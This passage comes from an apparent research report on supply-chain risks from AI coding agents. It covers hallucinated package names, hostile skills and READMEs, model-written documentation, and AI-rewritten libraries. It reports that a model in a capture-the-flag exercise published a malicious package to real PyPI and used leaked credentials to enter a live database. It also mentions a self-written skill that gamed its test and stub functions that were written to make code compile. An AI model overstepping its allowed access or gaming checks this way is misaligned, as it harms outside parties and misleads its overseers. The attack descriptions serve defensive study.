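| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 25% | – |
| Cursor, GPT-5.2 Codex | 7 of 20 | – | 20% |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 30% | – |
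| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 20% | 35% |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 35% | – |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro | 11 of 20 | 45% | – |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 65% | – |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 of 10 | 40% | 100% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 80% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |
| ZeroClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |
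| NanoClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |

The first seven rows are coding assistants, with overall rates of 20% to 65%. The last five are general assistants that install skills from ClawHub, with rates of 40% to 100%.

These are small samples. The lowest result for a coding assistant, four successes in 20 runs, is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 42%, and ten out of ten is consistent with anything above about 72%. All the coding runs used a single repository, librepods, for which most of the models had already shown a strong preference for one wrong address. There are only ten skill trials per row because a person ran each one by hand. The table is therefore good evidence that the attack can work on all of these products but poor evidence for ranking them, especially as each product ran a different model.

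Spira and colleagues also kept hostile content off the public internet. They published copies on GitHub and ClawHub with the original projects' harmless files, and swapped in the hostile versions on their own machines. They therefore didn't test whether a real attacker could get past whatever scanning those sites do.

OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 Codex resisted more than the other combinations. It read the skill's scripts before running them and sometimes refused, which is why its script figure is 40%. OpenClaw with the two Claude models ran the disguised script every time it reached it. Some of the coding assistants read the hostile files only after the user asked an innocent follow-up question, such as how to run the project, while Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes opened the README unprompted.

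The companies' replies suggest that few of them think the problem is theirs. GitHub said that letting people create repositories under available names is expected behaviour and that the risk comes from the agents. Cursor said that its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excludes attacks that get the AI to run untrusted instructions. Anthropic and xAI referred the researchers to other addresses for reports about model behaviour. ClawHub pointed to its automated security reviews but agreed that models turning a request into the wrong identifier is a supply-chain risk, and said it was considering reserving the wrong names that models are most likely to produce. Google filed a bug with its product team.

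Each reply is defensible on its own. GitHub can't easily stop people from choosing account names, and a model company can't control what a third party's assistant does with a guess. But the attack needs both a model's guess and an unregistered name, so a company that controls only one of them can easily justify closing the ticket.

### When the registrant was a model

In the spring of 2026, an AI system carried out the registration step itself on the real PyPI. Anthropic described the incident in a September 2026 assessment. Its model Claude Mythos 5 was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which the model has to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, and it published a malicious package to PyPI that 15 outside systems then installed.

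Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how Mythos 5 found a document in the fictional environment that looked like setup instructions for new developers. The instructions included installing a Python package that did not exist. Mythos 5 concluded that if it published a package under that name, the target's systems would install it. This wasn't strictly slopsquatting, because the name came from the document rather than the model, but it involved the same weakness, an instruction to install something that nobody had registered. Documents written by models can also create this weakness. For example, the invented npm name react-codeshift spread through instructions written for agents.

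The models in these exercises had been through Anthropic's normal safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that the company puts on its released products. Anthropic found in later tests that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the attack. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but it then decided it was in a simulation. In its July report, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, but by September it had changed its view and described the model's reasoning as biased and its behaviour as reckless.

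Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that automatically install new packages to examine them. PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour. Even so, one company's scanner leaked its credentials during the installation, and the model used them to get into the company's live database.

The incident suggests that PyPI can react quickly, at least to an openly malicious package. It also shows why download counts need careful interpretation. A new package with no users was installed 15 times in an hour, apparently only by scanners, so a report that a malicious package had thousands of downloads does not show that thousands of people or agents chose it.

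### Campaigns that court agents by other means

An attacker could get an agent to install a package by giving it a real name, a plausible purpose and good documentation. This may work as well as registering a name that a model invented.

*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs calls PromptMink and attributes to a North Korean group. Over seven months the attackers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages, mostly for cryptocurrency developers. Some were bait packages, which did something useful and contained no malicious code, but whose many dependencies included another of the attackers' packages that stole passwords, keys and other secrets. When npm removed one of the malicious packages in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and made the bait package depend on it.

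An agent that read the bait package's code would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious code was in a transitive dependency. In later versions, the attackers moved it into compiled files, which are much harder for a model to read than source code.

In February 2026, a commit that lists Claude Opus as a co-author added one of these packages to a developer's project for an automated crypto-trading agent. A month earlier, a bot on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, had mentioned using the same bait package to create a cryptocurrency token. Pezo infers from these cases, and from READMEs that promote how well the packages work, that the attackers were writing for coding agents more than for people.

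That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Human developers also read READMEs, and malicious packages with polished descriptions are much older than coding agents. A co-author line shows that Claude helped with the commit, but Claude may not have chosen the package, since the developer could have asked for it by name. The two known users were both connected with AI agents, but two cases don't show that agents were fooled more often than people. Pezo does identify one real difference between models and people. An attacker can test a description on a model as often as necessary before publishing it, which isn't possible with a human victim.

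Researchers have found that a skill, a set of instructions an agent loads, can also steer the agent towards a particular dependency.

The largest case labeled slopsquatting came in August 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes an attacker who published more than 700 packages in 48 hours, all of which download a program that gives the attacker remote control of the machine. The count later reached 788, and the security company Sonatype counted 846. The malicious code runs when a program loads the package, not when npm installs it, so npm's new default of blocking install scripts wouldn't have stopped it.

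Despite the headline, little evidence connects these names with AI models, and random or automated naming fits the evidence better. OpenSourceMalware wrote only that the names "appear" to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* gives a simpler explanation, that the attacker automatically combined a few recurring terms, such as "bnpl" (buy now, pay later), with other words. The Hacker News (2026) and OpenSourceMalware both trace the wave to a probable predecessor from the spring that used dependency confusion, in which an attacker registers a public package under the name of a company's private one so that the company's tools fetch the wrong package. None of these reports gives an example of a model suggesting one of the names.

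PhantomRaven is a stronger candidate. The security company Koi Security described this npm campaign in October 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* reports that the attacker chose names to exploit models' hallucinations. According to Endor Labs, the first wave had at least 126 packages with more than 86,000 downloads, and another 88 packages had appeared by February 2026. Endor Labs later added an unconfirmed claim that a security researcher had made the packages as an experiment, in which case the campaign may not have been an attack.

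### Rare, or hard to see

On one reading of this evidence, slopsquatting has been much discussed but has led to few attacks. Churilov found one confirmed malicious registration among 2,282 invented names in about six months. The August wave probably had nothing to do with models, the PromptMink packages had ordinary names, and Mythos 5 took its package name from a document. None of these cases includes a documented victim whose agent installed malware because a model had invented the package's name. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that Amazon believes attackers are only "beginning to probe" AI-based coding systems.

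About 4.4% of all the package mentions in Churilov's study were invented. If only one of the 2,282 names led to malware, and all the names came up equally often, about one mention in 50,000 would have pointed to a malicious package by November. If the 22 packages that Churilov didn't inspect were also malicious, the rate would be about one in 2,000. These rough estimates cover only models answering without looking anything up, and they would be too low if attackers preferred the names that come up most often.

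On the other reading, a low count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attack takes little effort and leaves few traces. Many invented names closely resemble real ones, so someone who registers one may be trying to exploit human typing errors, models' errors or both, and the registry would not show which. The victim may not know either. When an agent installs an unfamiliar package in the middle of a long job, a log records the installation, but the conversation in which the model suggested the package may not be kept.

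For packages, the first reading fits the evidence better so far. Attackers have had easier options that don't depend on a model making a particular mistake, such as compromising a popular package like litellm or writing a persuasive README. But this could change quickly, because an attacker needs only about a thousand dollars and no special skill. Six months of data on 2,282 names would not show the start of such a change.

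Repositories and skills are more concerning. An agent that doesn't search gets the owner of a new project wrong most of the time and often repeats the same wrong guess, and each newly popular project adds another name to guess. Nobody has published a count of how many of these wrongly guessed names strangers have registered. GitHub and the package registries could estimate it better than outside researchers because they receive the failed requests when agents ask for something that doesn't exist.

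## Documentation and instructions written by models

When a model invents a package name in a chat, usually only one user sees it. If the model writes that name into a README, a skill or a context file, the name can reach every agent that reads the file, whichever model the agent runs on. Other mistakes, such as a wrong parameter or a false description of what a function does, can spread the same way.

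### Why agents rely on documentation

Agents need documentation partly because libraries keep changing after a model's training ends. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much documentation helps after such a change. They collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries such as NumPy, pandas and SciPy, all from versions newer than the training data of the 11 models they tested. Each model had to write a short program showing the new usage. The prompt contained either a brief description of the change alone or that description plus the function's full documentation.

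With only the brief description, about a quarter of the programs ignored the change, and 42.55% of the others ran without an error. With the documentation, only 7% ignored the change, and 66.36% of the others ran. Working code rose from about 34% to 58% of all programs, the largest single improvement in the study. Telling the models to reason before writing and to check their code afterwards added less, raising the 66% figure to about 74%.

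All of these models were trained on data from before 2024, so current ones would probably do better. But even a much better model has to read the documentation or the source code to learn about changes made after its training data ends, and it may not know anything that would help it notice a wrong description.

### Plausible in one file, wrong across several

A model can easily write documentation that reads well, but getting it right is harder because what a function does often depends on code in other files. Gawde, Repantis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-as-AI-Service*, describe the resulting documentation as "locally plausible, yet globally wrong". They worked with a set of libraries at Meta containing about 200 source files.

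In one file, a comment describes a method as removing an object and freeing its resources. Nothing in that file contradicts the comment, but the method passes the removal to another part of the program, which removes the object only in the next processing cycle. An agent that trusts the comment may write code that assumes the object is already gone.

Gawde and colleagues don't report who wrote that comment, but a model wrote the tutorial in their other case. An automated pipeline researched the source code, drafted the tutorial, reviewed it, checked its technical claims and critiqued the result. The checking stage confirmed 17 claims about functions, fields and values, and the pipeline marked the tutorial as complete.

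The tutorial still contained an address that would fail because it named the resource folder after a prefix that already points there. The address was correctly formed, so the checker did not reject it. The tutorial also built an interactive object from a mesh, a custom 3D shape. The library automatically adds the part needed for direct touch when an object is a simple shape, but not when it is a mesh. Pointing at the object would therefore work, but touching it might produce no response and no error message.

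The researchers found these faults after giving the reviewing agent a tool for searching the whole codebase. They looked at only two cases and kept only findings that the agent had missed without the tool, so the study doesn't estimate how often generated documentation is wrong. It does show that a checker can confirm many individual claims without noticing that the program as a whole won't work.

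### An invented package in 237 repositories

The clearest case of a model's mistake spreading through written instructions is react-codeshift. Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced it to a single commit on October 17, 2025, which added 47 model-generated skills to the public GitHub repository wshobson/agents, apparently without human review. At least two of the skills, one for modernising code that uses the React library and one for upgrading dependencies, contained commands beginning `npx react-codeshift`.

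The `npx` command runs an npm package, downloading it first if necessary. jscodeshift and react-codemod are real packages that rewrite JavaScript code automatically, and the model seems to have merged their names. It also made up convincing paths to files inside the nonexistent package.

Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, had been searching npm and GitHub for `npx` commands that name unpublished packages. On January 14, 2026, Eriksen registered react-codeshift with an empty package so that nobody else could take the name. By then 237 repositories contained it. Most were forks, which are one-click copies of a whole repository. About a hundred kept the file at its original path. One user had copied it into more than 30 repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. In another repository, someone had replaced `npx` with `bunx`, the equivalent command in a different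 toolset, but kept the invented package name.

The 237 copies are limited evidence of use, because a person who forks a collection of skills may never load the one with the bad command, and Eriksen found no well-known repositories among the copies. Still, nobody who copied or edited the file had corrected the name in these copies.

npm's download counts are evidence that agents ran the command. The new package had about 74 downloads on its first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. Eriksen attributes the first day's downloads to registry mirrors and security scanners, which usually stop downloading an empty package after that, and the later ones to agents following the skills.

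The vendor infers that AI agents downloaded the package. The download counts don't identify who did, and Eriksen reports no log of an agent doing so. The downloads could also have come from a person following the instructions by hand, an automated build or a late scanner. Agents are a reasonable explanation because the commands appeared in files written for them, but the inference rests on 12 downloads over five days.

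### Context files

Generated text can also worsen an agent's performance without containing an error as obvious as a nonexistent package. Context files are a good place to look for this because more than 60,000 open-source repositories include one and most harnesses recommend having one. Several harnesses have a built-in command that makes the agent explore the repository and write the file itself.

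*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help, using four combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each agent attempted 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from less well-known ones, once without a context file and once with a file that a model had generated using the recommended command. The less well-known projects already had context files from their developers, so the agents also attempted those tasks with the developers' versions.

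The average success rate was 0.5 points lower with generated files on the popular projects and 2 points lower on the others. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.87 and 0.37). The increase in cost is much clearer, at 20% and 23%.

The developers' files raised success by 2.4 points compared with no file, a difference that could also be due to chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. Success was about four points higher with the developers' files than with the generated ones (7% in relative terms), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). It would not remain significant after a strict correction for the study's four comparisons, so the evidence is only suggestive. Some developers may have had help from a model, although a detector of AI-written text rated their files as much less likely to be generated.

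Agents followed the generated files, but the files didn't help. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for installing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Agents with a context file also ran more tests and read more files, which cost more money but rarely changed whether the solution was right. Most generated files included an overview of the repository, but agents didn't find the relevant files any sooner. GPT-5.1 mini spent steps searching for the context file and rereading it when the text was already in its input.

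Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the generated files mostly repeated what the agent could read elsewhere. To test this, they deleted all other documentation and reran three of the four combinations. The generated files then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files, so a generated summary can be useful in a repository without documentation. Having a stronger model write the file made no consistent difference.

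In a smaller experiment, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested newer models, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, on up to 17 tasks from three Python repositories. The agents made three attempts per condition, for 288 scored runs in total. They had either no context file, the project's own `AGENTS.md` in every prompt, or a set of wiki pages to consult when needed. For two of the repositories, the wiki was automatically generated and 10 to 18 times as long as the context file.

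Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without context and 55.6% with either the context file or the wiki. Codex passed 58.8% without context, 56.9% with the context file and 52.9% with the wiki. None of these differences is distinguishable from chance. The experiment is too small to rule out a useful effect, since by Khatri's calculation it would detect even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time.

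Khatri looked at attempts that failed only a few tests and found mistakes such as a badly designed optimisation or a check connected to the wrong place. A description of the repository wouldn't have prevented these mistakes, which may explain why context didn't help.

One project's context file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, which the agent couldn't easily have guessed. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt. With the context file, it ran the suite 2.44 times per attempt, and its attempts took about a quarter less time. The result comes from only five tasks, but it fits Gloaguen and colleagues' advice to limit context files to requirements that the existing documentation doesn't cover.

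Because agents readily follow context files, they are also likely to follow bad instructions in them, and attackers exploit this when they write hostile skills.

### Skills from people and skills from models

A skill gives an agent a procedure, which is more useful than a description of code the agent can read itself. Skills have also multiplied quickly. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million in public sources in spring 2026, including some duplicates, compared with 37,000 in a snapshot from January.

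SkillsBench measures the effect of skills by having the same model attempt each task with and without them, in the same harness and an identical copy of the computing environment. An automated test decides whether each attempt passed. This comparison controls for the model's baseline ability. The latest version of the paper covers 87 tasks, from spreadsheet work to intrusion detection, and 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts per condition.

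Curated skills, which human contributors provided independently of the tasks, raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The average gain was larger in natural science (28.8 points) than in software engineering (11.6), where models already know more of the procedures. Short and medium-length skills helped much more than exhaustive ones, although only five tasks had exhaustive skills.

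These gains probably overstate how much a typical skill helps. While constructing the task set, Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which results did not differ measurably between conditions, and reviewers had checked the remaining skills.

The researchers also tested skills that models wrote for themselves, using three of the combinations. An agent read the task and inspected its environment as needed, but was told not to solve it. It then wrote one or more skills using Anthropic's official skill for writing skills. A fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills.

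| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. An often quoted loss of 1.3 points comes from an earlier version of the paper.

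To find out why, Li and colleagues examined a few runs with especially large differences between conditions. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the new skills. In a Claude Code run, the skill-writing agent used up the available time. It had produced a correct answer but saved it in a temporary folder because its instructions forbade solving the task.

When agents did use the skills, they could repeat mistakes in them. For a task about a 3D scan, the skill-writing agent decided that the coordinates were in millimetres and wrote a script to convert them. Both agents that received the skill ran the script without question and reported a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill for the same task warned against this assumption. However, ten days after these runs, the task's automated test changed to accept the millimetre reading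 too, so the task may have been ambiguous.

The most successful self-written skill in the audit worked through a kind of cheating. The agent that wrote it could inspect the test environment, and the skill listed the exact page elements that the test checks. The skill helped with that task but would be of little use for others.

The audit doesn't fully explain the losses. A skill that the agents never open should leave the pass rate about where it was, not 11 points lower. Missing runs could account for about one point with Codex and three with Gemini CLI. Either the agents used the skills more in the runs that Li and colleagues didn't audit, or something else about the set-up lowered the scores. The result is therefore good evidence that this way of producing skills doesn't work, but it doesn't reliably show how bad the skills were.

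### Results in favour of model-written skills

In other studies, models write their skills after attempting the work, and the results are better.

In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt 75 SkillsBench tasks without skills. When an attempt produced something usable, the agent turned the record of that attempt into a skill, then tried the same task five more times. Their own agent, MUSE-Autoskill, scored 46.95% without skills, 53.42% with self-written skills and 59.67% with human-written ones. Codex and Claude Code, which ran on the same GPT-5.5 model, also gained from their own skills, by 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points.

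MUSE-Autoskill produced a usable skill for 47 of the tasks. On those, the agent scored 85.24% with its own skills and 81.17% with human-written ones. The other 28 tasks counted as zero in the overall score. The published averages imply that the agent scored about zero on them without skills too, and about 24% with human-written skills. So the agent's own skills made it more reliable at tasks it could already do, while human-written skills also helped it with tasks it couldn't.

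Testing a skill on the task it came from favors the skill, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. They found no answers copied into the skills, but some skills contained file names or number ranges from the original run. One skill, for controlling a heating system, recorded a tuning method that had worked once. When the agent used this skill, its success rate fell from 80% to 20%. On a different benchmark, self-written skills raised MUSE-Autoskill's score from 43% to 48%, while human-written skills raised it to 72%.

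*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing the skills on new tasks. Six models each attempted practice tasks in five areas, including software repair, spreadsheets and a simulated household. Five models each wrote a skill from the logs of each model's attempts. The model that had made the attempts then used the skill on different tasks in the same area.

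The skills helped in 75% of these pairings and hurt in 25%. Only 13% of the software and spreadsheet pairings got worse, but 47% of the household ones did. The gains were modest, averaging about two points for software repair. A model that was good at a task didn't necessarily write good skills for it. GPT-5.4 had the highest spreadsheet score without skills, but the skills it wrote gave the smallest average gain. The much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the skills that gave the largest.

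The strongest result for model-written skills comes from *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), in which an agent improved a skill through repeated trials. The agent reads the records of earlier runs, works out why they failed, proposes one or two revised versions and runs them to score them. A separate reviewer, which can't see the agent's reasoning, rejects revisions that change nothing important, are unusable as written or never get loaded. The agent can try up to four versions of each skill. The instructions for this procedure are also a skill, which the agent had improved beforehand in the same way.

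On 83 SkillsBench tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna running in Codex, these skills gave a pass rate of 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for the human-curated ones. When the procedure wasn't improved first, the pass rate was 55.9%, about the same as with the human skills. The model had one advantage in this comparison, because it could revise its skills against scored runs, while the human contributors wrote theirs independently of the benchmark. Still, the results show that a skill written by a model can be as useful as one written by people.

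### Whether anyone tried the text first

These results conflict less when the studies are compared by what source material the model had and whether the text was tested before an agent relied on it.

| Study | What the model wrote from | Tested and revised before use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | The repository | No | 0.5 and 2 points below no file |
| Li and colleagues | The task and its environment | No | 8.1 to 11.5 points below no skill |
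| Huang and colleagues | Logs of practice attempts | No | Better than no skill in 75% of pairings |
| Lin and colleagues (MUSE-Autoskill) | An attempt at the same task | Checked, with revision after a failure | 6.5 points above no skill |
| Tao and colleagues | Records of scored runs | Yes, up to four versions | 4.3 points above human-curated skills |

The order is suggestive, but the studies also differ in their models, tasks and scoring. Two of them can be compared more closely because both tested Codex with GPT-5.5 on overlapping sets of tasks. Its pass rate fell from 46.8% to 35.5% when it wrote skills before anyone had attempted the task, but its score rose from 44.80% to 47.52% when it wrote them from a previous attempt. The two experiments also delivered the skills to the agent differently, which matters because many agents in the first never opened theirs.

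Practical experience seems to help even without formal testing. Huang and colleagues' skills had no trial runs before the final evaluation, but most were still useful. Their results got worse when they built the skills only from failed attempts, presumably because a list of failures doesn't show what works. Lin and colleagues emphasise automated tests, but only 8% of MUSE-Autoskill's skills included any. Most of the benefit probably came from starting with a procedure that had already worked.

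Repeated trials help to find and remove mistakes. They can also reveal that agents never load a skill, which better instructions inside the skill can't fix. No study here compares the same skills with and without testing, so the size of this benefit is uncertain. Tao and colleagues' 4.8-point drop measures the value of improving the revision procedure, not of testing, because the agent still tested its skills in that condition.

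Testing a generated summary for accuracy doesn't make it useful if it repeats what the agent can read elsewhere. The context files that Gloaguen and colleagues generated helped only after the other documentation had been removed.

An agent that downloads a skill usually can't tell whether anyone has tried it, and the text is a poor guide to whether it works. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills whose effects they had measured and asked which was better. It chose correctly 46.4% of the time, no better than guessing. When the effects differed by at least five points, it chose the better skill only 15.8% of the time, which suggests it preferred fluent general advice to instructions that worked.

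The better skills tended to describe a specific way of failing and what to do about it. One skill's advice was to compute spreadsheet values in advance when the program that opens the file won't evaluate formulas. With three criteria based on this pattern, the judge's accuracy rose to 73.8%. Its accuracy would probably be lower on new skills, because the researchers derived the criteria from the same collection of pairs. But when they gave the criteria to the models writing the skills, results improved in all nine combinations they tried, by 1.55 points on average.

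Even testing the instructions can do harm. Running the react-codeshift command could have been harmful if an attacker had registered the name before Eriksen did.

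## Libraries and tools written by models

Models write libraries as well as documentation, though nobody seems to have published a count of AI-written packages on PyPI or npm. Existing measurements cover code repositories, and even there authorship is hard to establish.

### How much code models write

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces agents leave in a project's history. Some agents make commits, or saved changes, under their own accounts. Others add a line naming the tool to the commit message. GitHub Copilot and Cursor often leave only a configuration file.

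Counts of agents' contributions depend heavily on which traces researchers search for. In data up to October 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching for its account alone returned only 28,154, which would have missed about 97% of them. The ranking of agents also depends on whether researchers count commits or pull requests. OpenAI's Codex is the largest agent by pull requests but hardly appears among the commits, while the reverse is true of Claude Code.

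Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand to confirm that the commits came from agents, but they can't tell how many agent commits they missed. They put the total for all agents at about 320,000 commits a month, but date this to April 2026 in one place and mid-2025 in another. Their count for Claude Code grows by only 4% between October 2025 and April 2026, which is implausible for a tool that was spreading quickly, so they probably missed many of the later commits.

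*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories belonging to organisations that work on AI. By mid-2026, 17% of pull requests in these repositories contained traceable AI-written code. The true share is higher because many tools leave no trace, but the share may be lower elsewhere because AI developers probably use AI more than other programmers do.

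The same analysis found less human review where there was more automation. For the heaviest users, whom it calls fleet operators, a person other than the author formally reviewed fewer than 30% of pull requests. Among everyone else, pull requests with and without signs of AI got about the same amount of review when the results were weighted by contributor.

Detectors that judge the code itself cannot replace these traces. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) ran several of them on the history of well-known projects. For 2021, when few programmers had AI coding tools, they flagged 82% of the code in Go-github, a Go-language library for using GitHub, as probably AI-written. By 2025 the figure had fallen to 70%. The detectors must be responding to something other than AI authorship, perhaps the consistent style of a well-kept library.

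Companies that build models report much higher shares for their own work. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, but that figure covers one company, not the registries.

For most packages, users can only guess whether an AI wrote the code unless the author declares it. Three widely used or discussed projects have such a declaration, and their histories can be followed from the first version to the bugs that users found.

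### chardet 7

chardet is a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses, so that a program can turn the bytes into letters. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained it since 2012, puts its downloads at over 130 million a month. In early 2026 Blanchard rewrote it from scratch with Claude in five days, and released the result on March 2 as version 7.0.0, with the same package name and the same public functions. Any project that allowed new major versions got a different program at its next install.

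One aim of the chardet rewrite was to replace the old licence with a more permissive one. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, describes the long argument that followed over whether a rewrite by a model can change the licence. The other aim was to improve speed and accuracy. The rewrite identified 96.8% of 2,179 test files correctly, 2.3 percentage points more than version 6, and ran 41 times as fast.

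Blanchard was the main reviewer. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he says he "reviewed, tested, and iterated on every piece of the result using Claude." The test files constrained the rewrite, but some of their text was also in the data used to train chardet's statistical models, which may have inflated the early accuracy figures. Version 7.4.0 removed the overlap.

chardet's *Changelog*, which marks every entry that Claude helped to write, lists the faults that came to light:

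- On March 4, two days after the release, a fix stopped chardet from mistaking Git's commit identifiers for UTF-7, an old email encoding.
- On March 11, another restored the encoding names that earlier versions had returned. Version 7.0 had changed them without documenting it.
- On April 7, a fix removed a stray invisible character that some callers were getting at the start of their decoded text.
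- On April 12, a fix stopped a crash on about 2% of all possible two-byte inputs.
- In August, version 7.6.0 stopped chardet from recommending an encoding that could not decode the input it had been given.

The tests had run every line of the code by March 11, but that gave little protection. After the April 7 fix, the project added tests based on the published encoding standards. According to the changelog, these would have caught the stray character before release. The accuracy tests checked whether chardet named the right encoding, but evidently not whether a program that used the name would get clean text.

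The rewrite unintentionally changed some details of chardet's old behaviour that programs had come to depend on. This doesn't show that the rewrite made chardet worse. Version 6 had bugs too, and was slower and less accurate than the rewrite on the project's own tests. Claude also helped write most of the fixes.

### vinext

Next.js is a popular framework for building websites. Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes how Cloudflare, which hosts websites and carries their traffic, built a replacement called vinext in February 2026. Claude wrote almost every line, at a cost of about $1,100.

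Faulkner, an engineering manager, planned the architecture and often had to correct the model when it confidently built something that didn't match Next.js. Agents did most of the code review, with one commenting on each proposed change and another addressing the comments. The project had more than 1,700 unit tests and 380 browser tests, some taken from Next.js, and Faulkner routinely merged changes if the tests passed. Cloudflare called vinext experimental but also a "drop-in replacement", and one customer was already using it for a US government site.

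The security company Hacktron then ran its own AI scanner on the code. In *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext*, Pedhapati and Jaiswal report that the scanner produced 45 findings, 24 of which they confirmed by hand. They rated four as critical. Several of the 24 share a cause, and a few are only matters of code quality.

In the worst case, two people using a site at the same moment could receive each other's session data. The tests all passed because they had sent only one request at a time. Another fault could show one user's cached data to everyone. Next.js avoids this by not sharing cached responses to requests that carry login details, a rule its developers added after problems in real use. According to Pedhapati and Jaiswal, the rule is in neither the Next.js documentation nor its tests. A model working from the documentation and tests therefore has no basis for reproducing it.

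Other companies also found serious flaws. The chief executive of Vercel, which makes Next.js, posting as rauchg, reported seven confirmed vulnerabilities, two of them critical. *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) describes a way around vinext's login checks that the code-review company cubic found. Vercel competes with Cloudflare, and cubic and Hacktron sell tools for finding bugs, so all three had a reason to emphasize how serious the flaws were. The main findings hold up, since the flaws that Hacktron reported were later fixed. Pedhapati and Jaiswal add that first versions written by people are just as fragile.

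### Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs and installs npm packages. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's code moved from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

Over 11 days in May 2026, up to 64 instances of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines of Zig. Two other instances reviewed each piece of work. They saw only the changed code, not the first instance's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner read much of the code alongside the original and checked that the reviewers were catching real differences, but the change added about a million lines, far more than one person can read closely in that time.

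The existing tests therefore mattered more than anyone reading the code. Bun's suite has over 60,000 tests, which make about 1.4 million checks on Linux. They are written in TypeScript, so they apply equally to the old and new versions. Sumner merged the port once the whole suite passed on six platforms, with no tests deleted or skipped.

When Sumner asked for all the parts to compile, Claude replaced some functions with empty stand-ins, which compile. It also began writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing instances to reject code that needed such a comment, and both habits stopped within hours.

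By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that used to work and no longer did, and Sumner reports that all are fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the port put a necessary step inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of release builds, so automatic page updates worked for Bun's developers but broke for some users. In another, Claude left a placeholder number in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that limit and crashed.

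The port fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version and introduced 19 known regressions. Both counts come from someone with a stake in the project, and the port may have caused other regressions that nobody has noticed.

Many agents already depend on this code, because Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 17, before Bun formally released it. Willison (2026) found Bun version 1.4.0 in a copy of Claude Code when the newest public release was 1.3.14. An agent in Claude Code therefore runs on a largely AI-written program, whichever packages it chooses.

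All three projects reimplemented software that already had tests, documentation and years of use. A model writing a new library has much less to check its work against, so these projects may make AI-written code look better than it generally is. On the other hand, they attracted unusual scrutiny, since few packages have three companies looking for their flaws in the week after release.

### Comparing defects in AI and human code

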